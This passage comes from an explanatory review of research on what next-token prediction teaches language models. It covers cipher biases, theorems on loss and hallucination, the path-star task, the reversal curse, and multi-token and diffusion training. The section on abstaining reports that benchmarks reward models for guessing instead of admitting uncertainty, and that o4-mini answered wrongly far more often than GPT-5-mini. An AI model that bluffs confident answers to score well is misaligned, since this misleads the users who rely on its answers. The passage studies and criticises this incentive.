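Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured a prior more directly. They showed three small models random strings and asked which cipher shift had produced them. Because the strings were random, no shift was more plausible than another, but all three models clearly favoured some shifts. One version of Google's Gemma 3 strongly favoured a single low shift, possibly because Julius Caesar's cipher used a shift of 3, while Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely. The models'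 priors therefore don't simply follow how common each shift is on the web, where 13 is by far the most common. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether these priors lead to wrong answers on real messages.

AI models have since proved open mathematical conjectures, and the best of them would probably make few mistakes on the original tasks. The Bayesian argument implies that the effect will fade as models improve. If the likelihood of "changed" in the invented example falls from 0.05 to 0.001, its weight drops to 0.1 and the correct message gets 90 percent of the probability. Any remaining effect should appear on harder items, or in how much reasoning a model needs, as it did with o1-preview.

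Code tools should reduce the effect further. A program that shifts letters by 12 is almost the same as one that shifts them by 13, and its output doesn't depend on whether the message is a likely sentence. The model would only have to choose the right shift and copy the result accurately. McCoy and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks in informal tests. They took this result as support for their view, partly because running code seemed to be necessary for doing well. Later results weaken that point, since o1-preview did well on many of the same tasks by reasoning in text.

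### What causes the effect

These experiments are good evidence that common text was easier for the models of 2023 and 2024. The high scores of newer models make this less important in practice, at least for tasks like these, but they are consistent with the claim, which was only that rare cases are harder.

The evidence also partly answers the objection that later training might erase the traces of text prediction. The five original models had all gone through post-training, and o1-preview had also gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning, but the effect of output probability remained. Reinforcement learning may well have weakened it.

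The results show the influence of the training text much more clearly than that of next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues varied the sentences and the tasks but not the training objective, and they concede that other objectives could have the same effects.

People may have the same weakness to some degree, since they read probable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less affected than models because people can hold a rule in mind and apply it deliberately, but the researchers did not give people the same tests. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) offers a partial comparison, because people and 42 open models answered the same everyday reasoning questions. Human accuracy was about half a percentage point higher when the wording was one standard deviation more common, and about one point lower when the wording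 was one standard deviation less predictable to GPT-2. These effects are much smaller than GPT-4's drop from 51 to 13 percent, but the questions were not scrambled sentences or ciphers, and the analysis also adjusted for how strongly the models favoured the right answer, which could hide part of the effect of wording.

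## Mathematical results on what prediction teaches and why it yields errors

The cipher tests couldn't show what next-token prediction itself contributes. A theorem can help because its assumptions are explicit, so we can check whether predicting the *next* token is among them. But theorems usually describe much simpler models than the ones people use.

### What a low loss guarantees

The loss is lowest when a network reproduces the true distribution of next tokens. Real networks only approximate this distribution, and small errors on every token might add up to paragraphs that make no sense.

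In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) proved that a low loss rules this out under certain conditions. They use a distinguisher, a program meant to tell a model's text from real text. It receives the beginning of a real document, followed by k tokens from either the same document or the model, and outputs 1 or 0. For example, it might output 1 whenever a bracket stays open. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's text than for the real text. If no distinguisher up to a certain size has an advantage above a small number ε, programs up to that size can't reliably tell the two apart.

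The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. For any window length k, any ε and any limit ℓ on the distinguisher's size, minimizing the next-token loss produces a network whose text passes this test. The number of nodes grows at most in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, however long the documents are.

The proof works because any flaw that a distinguisher can detect can be used to lower the loss. Suppose a model leaves a bracket open in 10 percent of its continuations, while real text never does. We can build a better model by multiplying the probability of each faulty continuation by e^−0.1, or about 0.905, and rescaling all the probabilities so that they add to 1. This lowers the loss by about 0.0096 nats per window. In general, a distinguisher with advantage α lets us lower the average loss per token by at least α²/4k.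 The better model is only somewhat larger, since it mainly adds a copy of the distinguisher and some memory.

The argument also works in reverse. If moving to a slightly larger network lowers the best achievable loss by less than ε²/4k, then no distinguisher of the given size has an advantage above ε. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.00025 nats. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require finding a distinguisher or knowing which rule it checks.

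If a small program can check a rule of grammar or the steps of a calculation within the context window, a network that often breaks that rule or gets those steps wrong has a higher loss than necessary. This is a good reason to doubt that predicting one token at a time can teach only local word patterns.

However, the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size, which real training may not do. It also uses the loss on the full distribution of text, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text a network would need. The network may also need an extremely long time to run. Even with a vocabulary of two tokens, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, their upper bound on the number of computing steps has more than 100,000 digits.

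Some tasks probably do require very long computations. Cao and Vempala, like Yudkowsky, give the example of numbers followed by their prime factors. A small program can check such a line by multiplying the factors, so a network that passes the test must be able to factor. Computer scientists believe that factoring large numbers takes impractically long.

The test also starts every window from real text, as teacher forcing does. The guarantee therefore covers errors that build up over k tokens, but not those that build up over a whole document the model writes by itself.

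The theorem also compares the model's text with the training text, not with the facts, so a model can pass the test and still repeat falsehoods from the training text.

### What prediction teaches about words

A low loss also affects how the network represents tokens. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes another list for the context. The better the two match, the higher the token's score. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) proves that if the predictions are accurate, the distance between two tokens' embeddings reflects how different their usual contexts are. Nouns tend to appear in similar contexts, which helps explain why Elman's small network grouped words into nouns and verbs without being told to.

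The guarantee is weaker for rare tokens. Wang measures the difference between contexts on a scale from 0 to 1, with an error of up to √(ε/f), where ε is the overall prediction error and f is the frequency of the rarer token. If ε is 0.0001, the measured difference is off by at most 0.1 for tokens that each make up 1 percent of the text. For tokens that each make up 0.01 percent, it can be off by as much as 1, the full length of the scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

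Wang also derives benefits for other tasks, including probing and later training with rewards. Probes are simple models trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. Their extra error splits into one part from pretraining and another from having few labelled examples. In reward training, an accurate predictor leaves fewer options to sort through because it puts most of its probability on plausible tokens. A term in Wang's bound then grows with the logarithm of the number of plausible tokens rather than the size of the whole vocabulary. With 50 plausible tokens out of Instella-MoE's 128,896, the logarithm drops from 11.8 to 3.9.

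These results apply equally to models that predict the next token and models that fill in a masked token using the text on both sides. They also assume unlimited training text. Wang's only experiment is a simulation with 16 groups of artificial tokens, in which embedding distance and difference in context had a rank correlation of 0.79.

Wang's theorem does not determine which of many equally good solutions training will find. Thrampoulidis (2024) answered this question in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* for a simple case in which the representation of each context is fixed and training adjusts only the final layer. One example is the phrase "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", but not with "run".

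For tokens that followed the phrase in the training text, gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting parameters to lower the loss) makes the differences between scores match the observed frequencies. If "doctor" followed three times as often as "lawyer", its score ends up higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Tokens that never followed the phrase should get a probability of exactly zero, but softmax can't produce that. The weights therefore keep growing, in the direction that makes the smallest score gap between seen and unseen tokens as large as possible relative to the size of the weights.

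In this idealized model, the probability of "pharmacist" would fall towards zero, like that of "run", if the word never followed the phrase in training, even though it makes sense there. This result describes short, common phrases best, since long passages rarely occur twice. A model that fitted its training text this closely in every context would only repeat continuations it had seen. It would do very badly on new text, because the loss is infinite if even one actual continuation has a probability of zero. A good predictor therefore has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and it often can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

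### From judging statements to producing them

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

Errors in the training text could cause such answers, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), three of them then at OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model would hallucinate even if it learned from error-free text. The answer isn't obvious, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does one that only recites passages from its error-free training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*,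 they prove a lower limit on errors by comparing the task of producing valid statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid.

1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The symbols |V| and |E| stand for how many there are of each.
2. Let p be the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid texts, and let q be the model's distribution. The error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to texts in E.
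3. Set up a quiz called "Is it valid?". Half of its items come from p, and the other half are random picks from E, all equally likely.
4. Use the language model to take the quiz. It accepts a text as valid if q gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv.

The error rates then satisfy

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that q gives to all the texts above the threshold and the total probability that p gives to those same texts.

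The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the quiz, which are accepting a falsehood and rejecting a valid text. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts it only if it would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the quiz. The model rejects a valid text if it would produce it with a probability of 1/|E| or less. If δ is small, the model gives all texts with such low probabilities about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

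For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text and a model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model classifies them all as errors. It is wrong about the valid half of the quiz, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 percent.

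Now suppose the model always outputs "I don't know", which counts as valid, while real text always gives the date. The model never errs, but it puts all its probability on a sentence that real text never uses here, so δ equals 1. The bound then drops below zero and no longer guarantees any errors.

### The role of calibration

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose that texts above the threshold make up 70 percent of real text, but the model gives them a total probability of only 60 percent. Scaling their probabilities up to total 70 percent, and all others down to match, would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats per text. Training will push a network to make this adjustment if it is flexible enough. The gap δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this adjustment, so it is zero once no such adjustment can lower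 the loss.

Calibration usually means that events a forecaster considers 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. The bound requires much less, because it compares the model with real text at only one threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

### Facts that appear only once

We can turn the bound into a forecast once we know how many facts the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, a training text might contain 100 million mentions of birthdays, 20 million of which concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we hide one mention at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the rest of the text never gives that person's birthday. A new mention from the same source is in nearly the same position as the hidden one, so there is about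 a 20 percent chance that it concerns someone whose birthday is missing from the training text.

A birthday follows no pattern, so for these people the model can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The exact theorem is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers per question. With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, a singleton rate of 20 percent implies an error rate of at least 18 percent. With only one million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8 percent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get down to roughly the singleton rate, so about 20 percent is both the floor and an achievable result.

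The 20 percent is a share of questions, not of people, and it assumes that questions about each fact come up as often as that fact does in the training text. Kalai and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic, and they expect more errors when it fails. But there could be fewer if users mostly ask about famous people. The errors don't have to concern the facts that appeared once, since a model might well have memorized those. The result uses them only to estimate how many other facts are missing from the training text.

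The theorem holds even if the training text contains statements such as "I don't know", so adding more of them doesn't remove the problem. This is probably because such statements reflect gaps in their writers' knowledge, which don't indicate what the model doesn't know.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. The singleton rate alone would suggest a larger increase, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

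Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples. In tests on language models that they fine-tuned on biographies, this significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of 8 set-ups, by up to 40 percent, and accuracy held steady. This is better evidence for the role of calibration than the correlation is, because they changed calibration directly.

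The singleton rate doesn't explain all hallucinations. Most books and articles appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other people's references, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### Objections to the assumptions

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. In that version, a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would therefore count as a hallucination. That version also assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts.

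Under these assumptions, Das and Srivastava prove that a model almost certainly hallucinates if it innovates, meaning that it puts any probability on statements outside its training text. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training text alone won't fix it. The converse is trivial, since the training text contains only facts and any falsehood must be new. On this account, a model can avoid hallucinating only by making no new statements.

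But this conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this assumption would make discovery practically impossible. True statements are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones, so a model that couldn't tell which were true would almost never find a new truth. Yet AI models have helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

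Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a set of promising candidates, which the training text makes more likely to be true but does not establish as true. If each candidate has a 50 percent chance of being true, a model that proposes them makes, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. If the chance is 10 percent, it makes one discovery for every nine falsehoods.

They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA that would produce a given activity. They scored the proposals against results that came out after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries in both model families, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. The same property of the text seems to increase both falsehoods and discoveries. Repeating examples to reduce hallucination,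 as Miao and Kearns did, might therefore also lead to fewer discoveries.

The objection is much weaker against the birthday argument, because knowing thousands of birthdays doesn't make any particular date more likely for a stranger. Kalai and colleagues apply the singleton bound only to arbitrary facts like these, not to facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger.

### How much is due to next-token prediction

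The *Nature* article attributes these errors to "next-word pretraining", but the proof never uses the order of the words. For Kalai and colleagues, next-word prediction just means applying the chain rule, which works for any distribution over texts. They state explicitly in their preprint that the analysis applies to density estimation in general, and that producing one word at a time is statistically no more significant for a model than for a human speaker.

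So a model that learned to fit whole documents in some other way would face the same bound if it were equally well calibrated. The objective contributes because minimizing cross-entropy leads to calibration, but predicting the *next* token is only one way to minimize it, and the number of facts seen once is a property of the training text.

A model's design can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that decides this is too far back. If both versions are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. Models can have a similar problem with counting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, probably because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than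 as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

The preprint's comparison with human speakers explicitly ignores computation, and Cao and Vempala's factoring example shows that computation can matter. A list of products and their factors has the same probabilities in either order, but is far easier to produce if the factors come first. The order of prediction may therefore cause errors that the statistical bound leaves out.

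### Abstaining and the incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for calibrated base models. A program with a table of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

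The theorem doesn't require a truthful model to misestimate its own uncertainty. A model could correctly estimate that it has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a birthday right and abstain for that reason. The only calibration it would have to give up is the match between its answers and the distribution of real text. Post-training can cause this mismatch, and post-trained models are often less well calibrated than their base models.

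Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Guessing someone's birthday at random, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

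Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Penalties for wrong answers change the incentive. If a model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The preprint gives it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) At 60 percent confidence, the expected score of a guess is

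0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

while abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. At 80 percent confidence, a guess is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and the model should answer.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Some school exams have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the main benchmarks and to state the scoring rule in every question, which they call an open rubric. A wrong weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym, so the right level of caution varies, and a model has no way to determine it unless the test states the penalty.

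They tried this on four models with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average SimpleQA scores without and with the method.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
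| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's score on the ordinary test, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason to leave it out, but it raised every score with an open rubric. The models mostly abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

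The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of open rubrics. When the stated rule had no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the researchers switched to a method that picks the better of the two answers, and the small gains in that column come from this different method. A penalty also favours the original method when the model doesn't know about it. With a hidden penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Most of the incentive to abstain seems to come from the penalty, while stating it makes the test fairer and lets a cautious model guess when guessing is appropriate. For example, when the prompt included an instruction to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5 percent of questions and overtook o4-mini in accuracy.

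The experiment shows which methods a benchmark would reward, but it doesn't show that right-or-wrong grading caused today's models to hallucinate. Researchers would have to train the same model under both kinds of grading to show that. Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to everyday use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

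## Experiments that change the training objective

The proofs about hallucination hold for any method of fitting a distribution to text, so they can't show what predicting the *next* token adds. A more direct test is to keep the task fixed and train models on it with different objectives. Researchers have done this mostly with small artificial tasks, where they can work out exactly what a model has to learn.

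### Compounding errors

A common criticism of next-token prediction is that mistakes pile up. If a model has a 1 percent chance of choosing a wrong token at each step, and the errors are independent, its chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With a 0.1 percent chance per step, the result is only 18 percent. The calculation also assumes that exactly one response is correct and that the model can't recover from a mistake. But most questions have many acceptable answers, and a model can correct itself later in the text.

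Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this criticism is about generation, not learning. It assumes that training has produced a model that is right 99 percent of the time when the text so far is correct. A program that checks such a model's output and backtracks after errors might still get a good answer. They asked whether teacher forcing, in which the model always predicts from the true preceding text during training, can fail to produce an accurate model in the first place.

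### The path-star task

Their test uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one central point. The model gets a shuffled list of links, the starting point, and a goal at the end of one path. It then has to write out the path to the goal. Here is a small example:

8→3, 1→9, 5→8, 2→6, 1→5, 9→2; start 1, goal 6

This is easy to solve backwards. The only link into 6 comes from 2, the only link into 2 comes from 9, and the only link into 9 comes from 1, so the answer is 1, 9, 2, 6. But the model has to write the path forwards, and its first step from 1 could be to 5 or 9. It can only choose correctly by working out the later points first, which makes this a lookahead task.

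Teacher forcing makes all the other steps trivial. To predict what follows "1, 9", the model only has to find the link that begins with 9 and copy the number at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

A model that guesses the first step and copies the rest has a loss of about 0.69 nats on the first step and almost none on the others. Solving the task would lower the loss further, so the objective favours the right solution, but training has difficulty finding it. Once the model can copy, only the first step provides a training signal, and that signal doesn't reward partial progress. If the model has to combine four operations and has ten candidates for each, only one of the 10,000 combinations improves its guess. Cao and Vempala's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of failure,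 because it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss.

Bachmann and Nagarajan compared standard training with two alternatives. In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal back to the start, so every step is a simple lookup. In teacherless training, identical filler tokens replace the true path in the input, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, got completely right after training on 200,000 examples. Path lengths include the starting point.

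| Graph | Standard | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, the models did no better than picking a path at random. A small model given the right first step could complete even 40-point paths with hardly any mistakes, so compounding errors weren't the cause. Given a random first step instead, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 paths, which the models found hard to fit even in training. Mamba, a network with a different design from the transformers used in most language models, failed in the same way.

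The alternatives support the explanation, but teacherless training was unreliable. It worked in only 5 of 18 combinations of model and graph, and four of those five were with GPT-2 Large. Reversed training worked much more consistently, even though it kept the next-token loss and changed only the order of the answer.

### Solving the task with next-token prediction

Later work found more ways to solve the task without replacing the loss. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and changed how the graph was presented. When the links within each path stayed in order and the question came before the graph, a small next-token model learned the task in all 11 trials, for every graph size from two to five paths. However, this presentation reveals much of the structure the model is supposed to work out.

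In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund kept the links fully shuffled. Next-token models still learned small versions of the task when training hid parts of the true answer, mixed paths of different lengths, or used branching trees instead of single paths. Naming a random point on the path as the goal also helped. In the example above, a model can choose the right first step for goal 9 immediately, for goal 2 by going back one link, and for goal 6 by going back two. From the easier goals, the model learns the operations it has to combine for the harder ones.

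Several of these methods left the copying shortcut available, so the shortcut alone doesn't explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that the original task lacks the easier subproblems the model needs to learn from. The difficulty may not be planning, since most models still failed in a variant where they correctly identified a path's first point and only had to find its end, which involves no choice. None of Frydenlund's methods scaled well to larger graphs.

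Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the training data by copying a later part of the path, between two special markers, to before the first step. This raised accuracy to 100 percent on graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five points, from 50, 20 and 5 percent respectively. With two paths of ten points, accuracy rose from 50 to 91 percent, but only when the model wrote its own intermediate goal before starting the path.

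Next-token models can also solve very large versions of the task if they memorize the graph instead of reading it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the links of one fixed graph with up to 50,000 points. The models then found the first step of paths they had not been trained on, with up to 100 percent accuracy, even when the path examples trained them only on that step. Points on the same path had developed similar embeddings, so a model could find the first step with one comparison instead of a long chain of lookups. For the large graphs, the researchers had to include each link in both directions.

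The original failure therefore depends on both next-token training and a particular way of presenting the task, so it doesn't show that next-token training prevents a model from learning to look ahead.

### Creativity tasks

Whereas path-star questions have one right answer, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, studied tasks with many right answers, where the aim is to produce new ones. They compare these tasks to wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

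In one task, models train on triplets that consist of two siblings followed by their parent. The efficient way to make a new triplet is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. Under teacher forcing, however, the model predicts the parent with both children already in its input. This is easy, so training does little to teach the model to choose the parent first. Instead, the model has to learn which children are siblings pair by pair. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are about 250,000 such pairs but only 5,000 links between parent and child.

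Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Adding a teacherless objective raised this score for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in all four of their tasks, and nearly fivefold in two of them. The score rose mainly because the model repeated fewer training examples. Much smaller diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order, also scored up to five times as high as next-token models of similar size. Teacherless training helped next-token models of that size little or not at all.

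These results are stronger evidence against next-token training than the path-star results in one respect, because no order of the tokens would make three of the four tasks easy. The exception is sibling triplets, which become easier if the parent comes first. However, next-token models did learn the tasks, only less efficiently, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data.

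Without a random string at the start of each example, the Gemma models produced almost nothing new under either objective. In a first test on real text, larger GPT-2 models trained with the teacherless objective wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one news dataset. The difference was not always noticeable on a second dataset, and smaller models showed no gain in variety.

### The reversal curse

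A model that learns a fact in one direction may be unable to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, some with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others with the name first. Given the description, the model named the right person 96.7 percent of the time if it had learned the description first. If it had learned the name first, it never named the right person, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Rephrasing each fact 30 times didn't help, and neither did adding other facts stated in both directions.

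GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33 percent. This evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, but they can't retrieve the reversed fact from their parameters.

Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation for why a model trained on "A is B" can fail to recall A when given B. The sentence trains the model to predict B from A, but never A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this explanation by comparing next-token training with two methods that mask, or hide, some tokens. One uses a network that reads in both directions. The other trains an ordinary left-to-right model to predict a full sentence after a partly masked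 copy of it. In reverse tests on invented celebrities, next-token training scored close to 0 percent, the two-way network 86 percent, and the left-to-right model with masked copies 45 percent. Both masking methods fell to 0 percent when A was never masked, and so no training example required predicting it from B.

The model with masked copies still trained on the next-token loss, so fixing the reversal curse doesn't require a new loss. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text plus a copy with the word order reversed and names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They note that with ordinary training the problem persists even after trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare, and a fact that appears only once appears in only one direction.

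Hiding tokens doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because network design also matters. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, observe that filling the gap in "[blank] is B" trains a model to find A when B is on the right, but the reversed question, "B is [blank]", puts B on the left. They prove for a one-layer network that training on the first form can help with the second, because the network stores the connection from B to A separately from the positions of the words.

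A model that can answer in both directions may still not have learned a single fact that it can use either way. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal activity for a fact and its reverse differed about as much as the activity for unrelated facts or for different facts about the same subject, so the models seem to have stored the two directions separately.

### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction, a model predicts several future tokens from the same true text. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits the current form of the method to Gloeckle and colleagues (2024), who gave one network several outputs, each for a different future position. Huang and colleagues used only the ordinary next-token output when their models generated text, so any improvement had to come from training.

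Training a model to predict one extra token was enough for it to solve a path-star graph with two paths of five points. Accuracy reached 100 percent with 500,000 training examples, but stayed at 50 percent with next-token training. In a theoretical analysis of a small network, the improvement came from the extra output, which gives the first layer a separate training signal for finding the goal. The second layer can then trace the path back from the goal.

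They also used a tree that branches at every step, where copying along the path doesn't work. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, but next-token models improved with more data. The benefits varied widely on other puzzles. In 3-SAT, where a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10 to 87 percent when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. In Countdown, where it combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 percent.

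The extra objective can also have drawbacks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that the objective made next-token prediction significantly worse. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that a model may perform better and still rely on shortcuts that ignore the rules of the task.

DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, was trained with multi-token prediction alongside the usual next-token loss, as were Instella-MoE and Nemotron 3 Ultra. To find out how much the extra predictions contribute to such a model, developers would have to train it again without them.

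### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models depart further from next-token prediction. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. To write, the model starts with only hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, often many at a time, which can make it fast. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that developers of open diffusion models report about 2.5 times the output speed of next-token models at similar accuracy.

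An earlier study found that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training computation as next-token models to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check this figure and got 17.8 with the older scoring method, which averages over random orders of filling in tokens. When they scored each model using the order in which it would actually fill in tokens, the figure fell to 12.8.

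Most large diffusion models now write blocks of text from left to right, filling in the tokens within each block in any order. With this method and a more efficient network, the figure fell to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for blocks of 8 and 3.0 for blocks of 4. A block of one token would amount to next-token prediction, so diffusion partly closes the gap by becoming more like that method.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models predict held-out text better than next-token models when computing power is plentiful but text is so scarce that developers must reuse it many times. This is probably because each pass hides different tokens, which gives the model new problems to solve. Next-token models did better at first, especially when the amount of text was well matched to the computation.

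Diffusion should reduce weaknesses that come from always predicting in one direction, such as the reversal curse. There is less reason to expect it to stop hallucination, because Kalai and colleagues' lower bound doesn't depend on the order of prediction. For example, a model can't learn a person's birthday from training text that leaves it out, whatever order it fills in the tokens.

### From small tasks to large models

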